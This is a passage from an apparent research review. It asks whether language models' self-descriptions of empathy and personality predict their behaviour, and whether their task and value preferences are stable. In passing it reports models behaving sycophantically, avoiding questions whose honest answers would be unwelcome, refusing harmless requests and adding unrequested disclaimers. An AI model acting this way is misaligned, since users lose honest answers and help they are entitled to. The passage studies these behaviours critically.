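The researchers hypothesize that companies may train models to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human, but one of their own findings counts against this. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on the shared dimension, as were two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so companies do not seem to be aiming for a particular position. Testing open models at successive stages of training would show when the denials appear, but not whether they are true. A denial learned by rote could still be true, and a model that claims feelings before post-training may simply be continuing text as a person would write it.

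Many items may also have no true answer for a model. A woman who says that she is never irritated when someone cries can remember how she reacted to people crying. A model has no friends whose happiness it could be indifferent to, and in most settings it has no memory of earlier conversations. Its "never" could mean that it stays patient, that it has no feelings or that the situation doesn't arise, and all three get the same score.

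This reading, unlike the other two, explains why models' answers often change. An accurate report of having no feelings should stay the same when the wording changes, and so should a well-learned disclaimer. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the same question twice with an identical prompt, the two answers matched only 70 per cent of the time, although random sampling accounts for some of the mismatch. They also asked models to answer about whatever in their own processing comes closest to the human experience. Disagreement between models was then about 20 per cent higher than under the neutral prompt, and the models' rankings under the two prompts correlated at only .48 on a score built from the items most affected by framing. If there were a fact for the models to report, a question that allowed for their differences from people should have made the answers more consistent.

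Some items don't have this problem, because researchers can check whether a model changes the subject when a user mentions a problem, or whether it can tell that someone is sad. Such items may also produce steadier answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that questions written for language models yielded five factors, including verbosity and guardedness, that reappeared almost unchanged when the researchers split the data in half. But a model that consistently describes itself as brief may still write long answers.

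## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Studies comparing how models describe themselves with how they behave have usually found a weak relation or none. Most have tested personality traits and habits such as caution. The relation matters to, for example, a charity choosing a chatbot for its helpline. Asking each candidate how patient it is takes much less work than reading a few hundred of its replies, but the answers are useful only if models that describe themselves as patient also reply patiently.

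### Steadier answers, unchanged behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, first tested how post-training changes the way models describe themselves. They gave six open models two questionnaires, before and after post-training. One covers the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and the other self-regulation, such as sticking to goals. Each model answered every item 27 times under varying instructions and random settings. After post-training, the answers varied 40 per cent less on the Big Five and 45 per cent less on self-regulation. Agreeableness was the only trait whose scores did not become significantly steadier. The models also described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

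The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models several tasks from psychology. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after it was told that some would lose points. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Changing its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophancy. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. For each trait and task, the researchers used studies of people to predict the direction of the relationship. For example, people with more self-regulation take fewer risks, so models that report more of it should turn over fewer cards.

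About 24 per cent of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour on tasks were statistically significant, well above the 5 per cent expected by chance. But only 52 per cent of the significant links were in the same direction as in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The self-reports therefore had some relation to behaviour, but research on people did not help predict its direction.

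The largest models matched the human direction more often. Counting all links, significant or not, the figure was 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Only the result for Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance. Even if none of the 12 models had any real tendency to match people, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one result that far above chance. None of the 12 was a reasoning model, and newer models have since replaced them all.

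Han and colleagues also used persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a certain kind of character. They tested whether they could tell from a model's scores that it had been prompted to be agreeable. The odds that it had been were about 50 times higher for each standard deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness, but only about 3 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in sycophancy. Even with the most effective of the three wordings, the increase for sycophancy was only about 40 per cent. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed models' self-descriptions, but had no reliable effect on how many cards they turned over.

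Sycophancy may be a poor test of agreeableness. A kind person can disagree with a friend about a moral dilemma, and a model told to be kind may do the same.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict particular actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. Several of the same researchers therefore asked 11 models more specific questions about the task itself, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

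The models answered these questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table shows how their answers correlated with their behaviour. The honesty row uses the models' attitudes and the other rows use their intentions.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | .22 | .12 |
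| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. But in that arrangement, a model's statement that it will stand by its opinions is still in its context when a user disagrees with it. Moving the questions to a separate conversation removed the relation for sycophancy. The models' self-descriptions stayed much the same, with a correlation of .59 between the two arrangements, but their sycophancy in one arrangement did not predict their sycophancy in the other (−.02).

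Users rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire before asking for help, so the separate conversations are the better guide to everyday use. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation overall between self-description and behaviour. For Qwen3 235B, the most successful model in the earlier study, the relation fell from .72 to −.14. Persona prompts made self-descriptions more consistent from one conversation to the next, but they did not restore the relation for any model that had lost it.

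On the implicit bias task, stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as fitting their theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A dependable negative relation is useful for prediction once someone knows about it. However, a theory is harder to prove wrong if it counts both a positive relation on three tasks and a negative one on the fourth as successes.

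All these correlations compare a model with itself under different settings, but the charity needs to know whether a model that calls itself patient is more patient than its competitors.

### Comparing one model with another

Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, compared 25 models from 17 developers in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He thought earlier questionnaires might have failed because they asked about human traits, so he wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

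The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual measures. Its five factors had Cronbach's alphas of .93 or higher, and the models' scores hardly changed between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them on the same five factors. Three language models together rated all 2,500, but none rated replies from its own developer's models.

| Quality | Self-description and human ratings | Language-model ratings and human ratings |
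|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | .18 | .59 |
| Deference (withholding judgement) | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness (caution and refusals) | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness (originality and opinions) | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers) | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

The average correlation of .09 is close to the .10 between people's self-rated empathy and their test scores, although the human figure compares self-ratings with ability and this one compares them with behaviour. Noisy ratings cannot explain most of the low correlation. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five and agreed well with the language models' ratings, so there were real differences that the self-descriptions could have matched. But Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly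 more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. The correlation was .40, and noise in the measures would have limited it to about .56 even with perfect self-knowledge. But with only 25 models, the margin of error runs from −.18 to .70. Self-rated verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words a model wrote and at .35 with how often it offered further help, so it may reflect a habit of adding unrequested extras.

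Models' self-descriptions also depended on how the question was asked. Some items described a situation, and the model chose what it would do. Rankings of the models based on these items were almost unrelated to rankings based on direct statements about the same tendencies (−.07).

On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the language models' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. This is a single result, but it suggests that models may apply a common standard for a good assistant that people only partly share. If so, researchers who use one model to check another's claims to be empathic could find agreement that human readers would not support.

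### Recognisable questions

Models may answer questionnaires consistently because they can recognise what the items are about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models assigned to prewritten replies to real requests. An earlier study had linked each reply to values or personality traits by finding out which people identified with it. If questionnaire answers predict behaviour, a model whose answers rank kindness highest should assign relatively high probabilities to the replies that kind people identified with.

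Two values questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of .74, but rankings based on replies correlated with the questionnaires at only about .30. For personality, two questionnaires correlated at .77, but their correlations with the reply-based rankings were .26 and .11. The personality figures are rough because each ranking has only five traits. The replies seem to be reasonable test material, because people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with.

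The researchers found that models could easily recognise what a questionnaire item was meant to measure, but had much more trouble with the requests and replies. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. A high Cronbach's alpha may therefore partly show that a model recognises related questions and gives the approved answer to each. Most empathy items, such as a statement about enjoying making other people feel better, are at least as easy to recognise.

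The probability a model gives a ready-made reply is only an indirect measure of its behaviour, since the model might never write that reply itself. To check for this, the researchers mixed five ready-made replies with ten the model had written. The most likely ready-made reply typically ranked fourth of the 15, so the ready-made replies weren't very different from what the model would write.

### Empathy items as advice

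Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, come closer to testing empathy. They took items from four empathy questionnaires, including Davis's index, the QCAE and the Toronto questionnaire, along with items about assertiveness, impulsiveness and regulating emotions. They rewrote each suitable item as a statement about what the model advises. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a statement that the model recommends doing so. They then used a language model to write dilemmas in which a user has to choose between following that advice and doing the opposite.

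They compared how strongly 25 models agreed with the statements to the advice the models gave in the dilemmas. For this comparison, they used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because a model that generally favours seeing the other side could sensibly make an exception when the other side is plainly wrong. Models that agreed more strongly with the statements for a trait often did not follow them more closely in their advice. Within a single model, the statements it endorsed most were not consistently the ones it followed most, and for some traits the relation was negative.

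In the researchers' most striking example, all 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive choice more than half the time. How often a model gives impulsive advice depends on which dilemmas the researchers include, so half of the dilemmas is not equivalent to the midpoint of the rating scale. The failure of self-ratings to predict which models are more impulsive is more convincing because it does not have this problem.

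The dilemmas also show why more empathy is not always better. People preferred the more empathic action in about 42 per cent of ratings. In a related dilemma about regulating emotions, a manager whose team is panicking about layoffs asks whether to admit being afraid too. Ninety per cent of people recommended hiding the fear, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured what models tend to recommend, but not whether they understand how people feel. They dropped items about skills, such as being able to tell when someone is lying, because such items cannot be turned into advice. Their study therefore compares self-description with behaviour, but does not test how either relates to ability.

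### Replies that readers rate

People who turn to a chatbot in distress see only its replies, not its test scores or questionnaire answers. Researchers often use a third kind of measure, in which readers rate how empathic a reply is. These ratings need no answer key and do not depend on the writer's self-description, but they depend on the reader.

Readers usually prefer the models' replies to people's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) summarises two reviews. *AI-Generated Empathy*, by Desmond Ong and his colleagues, reports that all 19 comparisons favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen AI reply would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one about 65 times in 100. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and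 colleagues, 2025), which covers patient care, found an advantage for AI in 13 of 15 studies.

Chatbots appeal to people partly because they are patient. Ong points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that a chatbot will write him a long response at two in the morning and never gets tired. But length and availability cannot explain the results of Gueorguieva and colleagues, who had models reply to the same 101 Reddit posts as people with degrees in psychology or a related field. Readers rated each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it.

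| Writer | Average empathy rating | Average length in words | Replies that fit the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.71 | 234 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.18 | 234 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.14 | 147 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.20 | 166 | 90% |

The last column refers to a pattern the researchers found by labelling the parts of each reply. A typical reply opens by restating what the person said and telling them that their feelings make sense, sometimes with sympathy. It then moves to advice and information, with more restating and encouragement in between. If a man writes that his dog of twelve years has died, the reply might say that losing a companion of twelve years is devastating and that it is natural to feel lost, then suggest making a photo album and talking to a friend. The pattern usually covered more than 80 per cent of a reply that matched it.

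Gueorguieva and colleagues tested the same template on replies from three newer models to 1,000 other posts. The template fitted 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies, but only 6 per cent of popular replies by Reddit users. The Reddit users mentioned an experience of their own in 68 per cent of their replies, compared with 17 per cent for the people with psychology degrees and none for the models in the first study.

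The researchers asked the psychology graduates for the best empathic response they could give, which calls for maximal performance, while the Reddit users wrote because they wanted to. Trying hard may therefore bring people closer to the template, although training in psychology could have the same effect. The models were also told to be empathic, so their ratings measure what they write on request, not how often they offer comfort without being asked, for example when someone who wants a recipe mentions that she is cooking for one now.

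The researchers suggest that models get high ratings because they have learned a template that people like. That is plausible, but models differ from people in many other ways, such as fluency and spelling. A better test would be whether human replies that fit the template also get higher ratings than those that don't.

If the template does account for the ratings, a reply can seem very empathic without much insight. Restating the man's loss takes some understanding, but he has already said what he lost. Noticing that he feels guilty about waiting too long to call the vet would be harder if he never says so. The FACET results fit this possibility, since the models that were good at identifying emotions were not generally the ones whose replies won.

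Ratings also depend on what readers believe and want. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues report nine studies in which 6,282 participants read AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic when they thought a human had written them. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an experiment on relationship advice in which the label made no such difference, and readers preferred the AI's advice whichever label it had.

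*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) adds that the advantage of AI came mainly from participants who had wanted to talk to an AI. When a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores showed no matching difference. Similar replies therefore seemed more empathic to people who had chosen to talk to an AI.

### Measuring ability and self-description in the same models

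To find out whether the distinction between ability and trait holds for language models, researchers need to measure several qualities in many models, using both a scored test and a self-report scale for each quality. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this kind of design, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, in 1959.

Including a quality that has nothing to do with empathy makes the results much easier to interpret. Suppose researchers test many models on understanding emotions and on arithmetic, and also ask the models how good they are at each. The correlations in this table are invented:

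| | Emotion test | Arithmetic test | Emotion self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic test | .70 | | |
| Emotion self-rating | .30 | .28 | |
| Arithmetic self-rating | .27 | .32 | .65 |

The rest of the table makes it doubtful that the correlation of .30 between models' emotion test scores and their emotion self-ratings means they know something about their emotional skill. Emotion test scores correlate almost as strongly (.27) with self-ratings on arithmetic, and the two self-ratings correlate much more strongly with each other than either does with its own test. The most likely explanation is that capable models do well on everything and are slightly more confident about everything. When arithmetic scores are held constant, the correlation between the emotion test and the emotion self-rating falls from .30 to .15.

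Campbell and Fiske's criteria require two measures of the same quality to correlate clearly above zero. The two must also correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other qualities, including those that use the same method. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports 360 such comparisons for personality traits in characters played by language models. Ninety-nine per cent met the requirement of a correlation above zero, but only 68 per cent met all the criteria. Characters are an easier case than models answering as themselves, because a character's description can shape the answers under every method.

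Data from Williams and Rosman show why the extra measures matter. They gave 11 models both the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding and the Toronto questionnaire, and the two sets of published scores correlate at about .75. This is weak evidence that models know their own empathy far better than people do, because the correlation falls to about .37 without the three strongest models, which have the three highest Toronto scores. Many of the other scores are zeros that may reflect refusals or scoring errors. A test of arithmetic might have correlated with the Toronto scores just as well.

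A better study would test as many models as Taubenfeld and colleagues did and use the scored tests from Williams and Rosman. The self-report items should describe things a model does, such as noticing when a user is hiding disappointment. Half of them should be reverse-keyed, and the models should answer them in separate conversations from the tests. Reader ratings of the models' ordinary replies would add a third method. If self-descriptions predicted these ratings but not the test scores, they would be measuring something real about how models behave, as trait theorists say questionnaires do in people.

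### Too few models and too little variation

The main difficulty is finding enough models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of *r* at the usual level of significance, a study needs roughly

*n* = 3 + (2.8 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

The formula gives 47 as the number of models needed to detect a correlation of .40, close to Contreras's estimate of 50. Detecting a correlation of .10, as found in people, would take about 780. A study with 25 models can reliably detect only correlations above about .53, so it could not distinguish a weak correlation between self-description and skill from none.

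Models from one developer also resemble one another because they share training data and methods. If a study has 24 models in six families of four, and scores within a family correlate at .50, the models provide about as much information for estimating an average as ten unrelated models would (24 / (1 + 3 × .50) = 9.6). In Contreras's study, removing OpenAI's four models substantially changed the verbosity factor. Running the same models more often doesn't help. Using hundreds of personas would supply enough respondents, but Han and colleagues found that persona prompts can change a model's self-description while leaving its behaviour much the same.

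Scores near the ceiling cause a different problem. If nearly every model gets full marks on a set of stories, the test cannot separate the more able from the less able, and no self-rating can correlate with it strongly. Suppose the true correlation is .50 across models of all kinds, but a study includes only leading models, whose test scores vary 30 per cent as much. The expected correlation is then

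.50 × .30 / √(1 − .50² + .50² × .30²) = .17

Including weaker models would restore the variation, but much of it would come from differences in general capability. Using harder tests would be better, such as FACET, on which no model came close to full marks.

Models' scores on measures of behaviour can also vary too little for differences in their self-descriptions to predict much. In the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, ten models from different families agreed with one another in their advice at least 83 per cent of the time, on dilemmas that divided people evenly.

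Researchers could avoid some of these problems by changing one model instead of comparing hundreds of unrelated ones. They could train copies of an open model to be better or worse at reading emotions, without training them on any statements about themselves, and then ask each copy how well it reads people. If the self-ratings rose and fell with the test scores while ratings of arithmetic stayed the same, that would show that the model's self-description depends on its skill. The result would apply only to that model.

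## Whether language models have stable preferences

Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they do, so some researchers instead record what models choose. A charity could show a chatbot two messages, one from a frightened caller and one asking how vaccines work, and see which one it answers. A single choice is weak evidence of a stable preference, because the model might pick the other message if the charity reversed their order or reworded the instructions.

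### What would count as a stable preference

A stable preference has to persist across wordings, orderings and contexts, and it also has to fit with the model's other choices. If a model prefers explaining gravity to fixing a printer, and fixing a printer to giving advice about a breakup, it should prefer explaining gravity to giving the advice. Economists call this transitivity. Choices that violate it form a cycle, which no ranking can describe. A person with cyclic preferences might lose money by paying a penny for each swap from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, which leaves her with what she started with. A model that chooses tasks in a cycle doesn't lose money this way.

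No model passes these tests perfectly, so researchers must decide how much inconsistency to accept. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' preferences among films, required an average consistency of at least .95 within pairs of films and an average correlation above .80 between rankings from repeated runs. It also compared the number of cycles with the number expected by chance.

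A model that chooses at random between each pair of three options will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. A model with a real ranking that picks the higher-ranked option 70 per cent of the time will produce cycles in about 21 per cent of trios, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time will produce them in about 5 per cent. A fall in cycles may therefore show only that a model has become more decisive about a ranking it already had.

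### From pairs of choices to a ranking

The usual way to turn choices between pairs into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option *i* a score *θᵢ*. The probability of choosing *i* over *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *e*^*θᵢ* / (*e*^*θᵢ* + *e*^*θⱼ*)

Suppose a model chooses the gravity question over the printer two times in three (odds of 2 to 1), and the printer over the breakup three times in four (3 to 1). If the breakup has a score of 0, the printer's score is ln 3, or 1.10, and the gravity question's is ln 6, or 1.79. The formula predicts that the model will choose gravity over the breakup with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 per cent of the time. If it does, one set of scores describes all three choices, but if it usually chooses the breakup, no scores will fit because the choices form a cycle. With hundreds of options, researchers find the scores that make the observed choices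 most probable, then check whether those scores predict other choices that were set aside.

Position bias is a habit of favouring whichever option comes first or second. To separate it from preference, researchers show the options in both orders, or in random order, and add a term *α* for the advantage of coming first:

*P*(*i* over *j*, with *i* first) = *e*^(*θᵢ* + *α*) / (*e*^(*θᵢ* + *α*) + *e*^*θⱼ*)

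For example, a model might choose the printer task over the breakup task 90 per cent of the time when the printer comes first, but only 50 per cent when it comes second. These are odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, which would result from a 3 to 1 preference for the printer combined with a 3 to 1 advantage for the first position (3 × 3 = 9 and 3 ÷ 3 = 1). Without position bias, the model would choose the printer 75 per cent of the time. If it instead chose whichever task came first 90 per cent of the time, the two tasks would have equal scores.

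This correction removes the bias only from the scores. If someone gives the model a list of two tasks, its answer will still depend partly on their order.

### Coherent answers about imaginary outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed that language models have coherent preferences, which become more coherent as models become more capable. Much of the recent research responds to this claim. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They turned the choices into scores with a model closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, which also lets some outcomes have noisier values than others.

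In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of trios formed cycles. In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the scores predicted 92 per cent of the GPT-4o choices they had set aside, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same across seven languages and when prompts contained typing errors, labelled the options differently, or placed the question among pages of software code.

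Even large models sometimes picked the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models answer "A" to express indifference when they aren't allowed to say so. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o has a slight bias towards "A", which decides its answer only when the options are nearly equal. On either explanation, its choice between the car and $3,000 doesn't show a stable preference, but its choices at the other two amounts may.

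The researchers take the results as evidence that models have acquired value systems. The models' answers are coherent, but a model could also give coherent answers by learning how people rank outcomes. Nearly everyone would rank $500,000 above $10, and a model that knew this could answer consistently without preferring either. The results also cover only stated preferences, since the models never received the outcomes they chose.

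### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) showed 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to pick one task from each pair and then do it. The method resembles the Empathy Selection Task for people. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For a given length of output, models generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. More capable models showed a larger difference. The correlation between capability and the size of this difference was .83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and .58 among the nine that don't,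 though the second correlation could be due to chance.

Models that show tedium aversion may avoid long lists for reasons other than boredom. For example, a model may have learned that it is more likely to make a mistake in a list of 160 temperatures than in a list of 80. This explanation would be less plausible if the models also avoided long, tedious tasks that they always got right.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, in categories such as troubleshooting and ethical judgement. Models preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and all 20 models tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for recommendations. Models also labelled questions for features such as tone and risk of harm, which let the researchers estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant. The table converts some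 of the Elo scores into the chance that a model would pick a question with the feature over an otherwise similar question without it.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A reply could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call avoiding unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". An older model might have told a novelist that her bad book was wonderful, whereas the models in this experiment would rather answer someone else's question. But the experiment doesn't show that they would be less honest with the novelist if hers were the only question, as is usually the case when someone uses a chatbot.

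Models also preferred questions with a distressed tone when other features were held constant. This is compatible with their reluctance to give relationship advice, even though people who ask for such advice are often upset. A model may be drawn to a distressed question about a lost passport but put off by one about an unfaithful husband because the honest answer is painful. The finding about distress is one of the less certain ones, since the 20 models agreed poorly on the emotional tone of the questions (.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed somewhat better on which truths would be unwelcome (.57).

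A final experiment used tasks from real occupations. Models tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work over real estate. They agreed less about sectors of the economy than about types of question. The typical correlation between two models' rankings was .53 for sectors and .79 for question types.

### Whether coherence rises with capability

For the Quora questions, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern as Mazeika and colleagues. More capable models produced fewer cycles (*r* = −.67) and had stronger preferences (*r* = .51). The two results are not independent, because stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even if the underlying ranking is no more orderly.

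Position bias also complicates the comparison. On the occupational tasks, listing an option first multiplied the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose it by about 257. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the second option. Reasoning models had much smaller biases on average, perhaps because they consider both options before answering. The researchers removed position bias from the scores but not from the count of cycles, so a model that mostly answers by position will seem to have incoherent preferences about tasks.

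When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only slightly for the questions, to −.60. For the occupational tasks it was −.25 among the 13 remaining models, too weak to distinguish from zero. The researchers prefer the results for all 20 models, because a model that chooses in cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a model chooses coherently. But the smaller set is more informative about whether capable models have better-ordered preferences about work, and it provides good evidence of a correlation only for the questions.

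The study also used one wording for each experiment, all in English, and asked each question in a fresh context. It shows that models' choices are far from random and that many depend on the tasks, but it provides little evidence on whether the choices stay the same when the questions are reworded. Mazeika and colleagues tested rewording, but only for imaginary outcomes. No single study has yet shown that models' choices among tasks they actually perform meet all the criteria for stability.

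### When models can say "it depends"

A forced choice produces a winner even if the model has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by letting 24 models answer that two values were equally important or that it depended on the situation. They measured each model's preferences among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways. For stated preferences, the model compared two values in the abstract. For revealed preferences, it chose between actions in detailed dilemmas, such as whether to lie to save a sick child. They then ranked the values separately by stated and revealed preferences, leaving out neutral answers, and correlated the two rankings.

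The result depended heavily on which answers the models were allowed to give. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between its stated and revealed rankings was about .2. When it could give neutral answers about values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about .7. When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

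The rise in correlation comes from less noise in the stated ranking. A model that has to choose between privacy and creativity may answer almost at random. If it can say "it depends", the ranking rests mostly on the comparisons where it has a clear preference. The fall comes partly from discarding so many answers. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, which left few answers for ranking the values. A correlation near zero in these conditions doesn't show that models act against their stated values.

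These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Mahajan and colleagues describe choices in the dilemmas as revealed preferences, but the models only say what they would do. Wang and colleagues count a choice as revealed only if the model has to act on it. Indifference also cannot explain their largest effects. The gap between a model's most and least preferred types of question was typically over 600 Elo points, which means it would choose the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. Many models might have reported no preference between types ranked closer together if the experiment had allowed it.

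Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring the two rankings closer by putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, but this often made the match worse. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a similar gap in medical decisions. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it. Suppose a model must either diagnose a disease or rule it out. If it diagnoses a disease it thinks is only 20 per cent likely, it is treating a missed case as at least four times as bad as a false alarm, because .20 × 4 = .80 × 1. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with fixed weights for the two errors. When asked to state these weights, the models gave answers that described their decisions poorly, so a model can have fairly consistent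 preferences and still be unable to report them.

### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistencies as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that this is often wrong. They asked seven open models, all much smaller than the leading ones, to make several kinds of comparison. In one, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

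To test whether noise could explain such results, the researchers used a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. These were 67 and 75 per cent in the example with gravity and the printer, so the model should choose gravity over the breakup at least 75 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

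Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings and uses one or another on each occasion. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voters can produce the same kind of cycle in an election. On the dilemmas about the car, the researchers estimate that Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly five. For answers pooled from many people, the estimate was between two and three rankings.

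Several rankings usually predicted new choices better than one did, but the rankings may not represent different values. Some models also seemed to have several rankings of American cities by population, which has only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which looks more like confusion than a difference in values. The estimate of nearly five rankings is also doubtful, because the method allowed at most five and was less accurate when the researchers tested it on artificial data with five rankings.

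This is the clearest conflict with Mazeika and colleagues, but it is smaller than it looks. A model can break the stricter rule without producing a cycle, for instance by choosing A over B 80 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues' scoring method can fit these choices because it allows some options to be noisier than others, but it cannot fit the cycle with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Settling the disagreement would require testing the same models on the same options, since a large model may rank kayaks and cars consistently while a small one has no consistent ranking of whom to run over.

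Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of the results. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently, with few or no cycles, and all were risk-averse. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. A model can therefore rank options consistently even when the strength of its preferences varies. This variation changes which option the model chooses mainly when it values the two nearly equally, as with GPT-4o's choice between the car and $3,000.

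A related problem is that models' numerical judgements can contradict each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to six models and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much more one option could cost than another before the person was indifferent between them. If a model's answers to the first question were $300 for one room and $200 for another, its answer to the second should have been $100, but often the answers didn't match. Even the values that best fitted all the answers were typically off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 13 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two questions clearly favoured different options.

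These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so their inconsistency isn't evidence that they lack preferences of their own. The study's test was also much harder than a ranking, because a person can consistently prefer the sea view to the car park and still put a different dollar value on the view each time they are asked.

### Preferences without feelings

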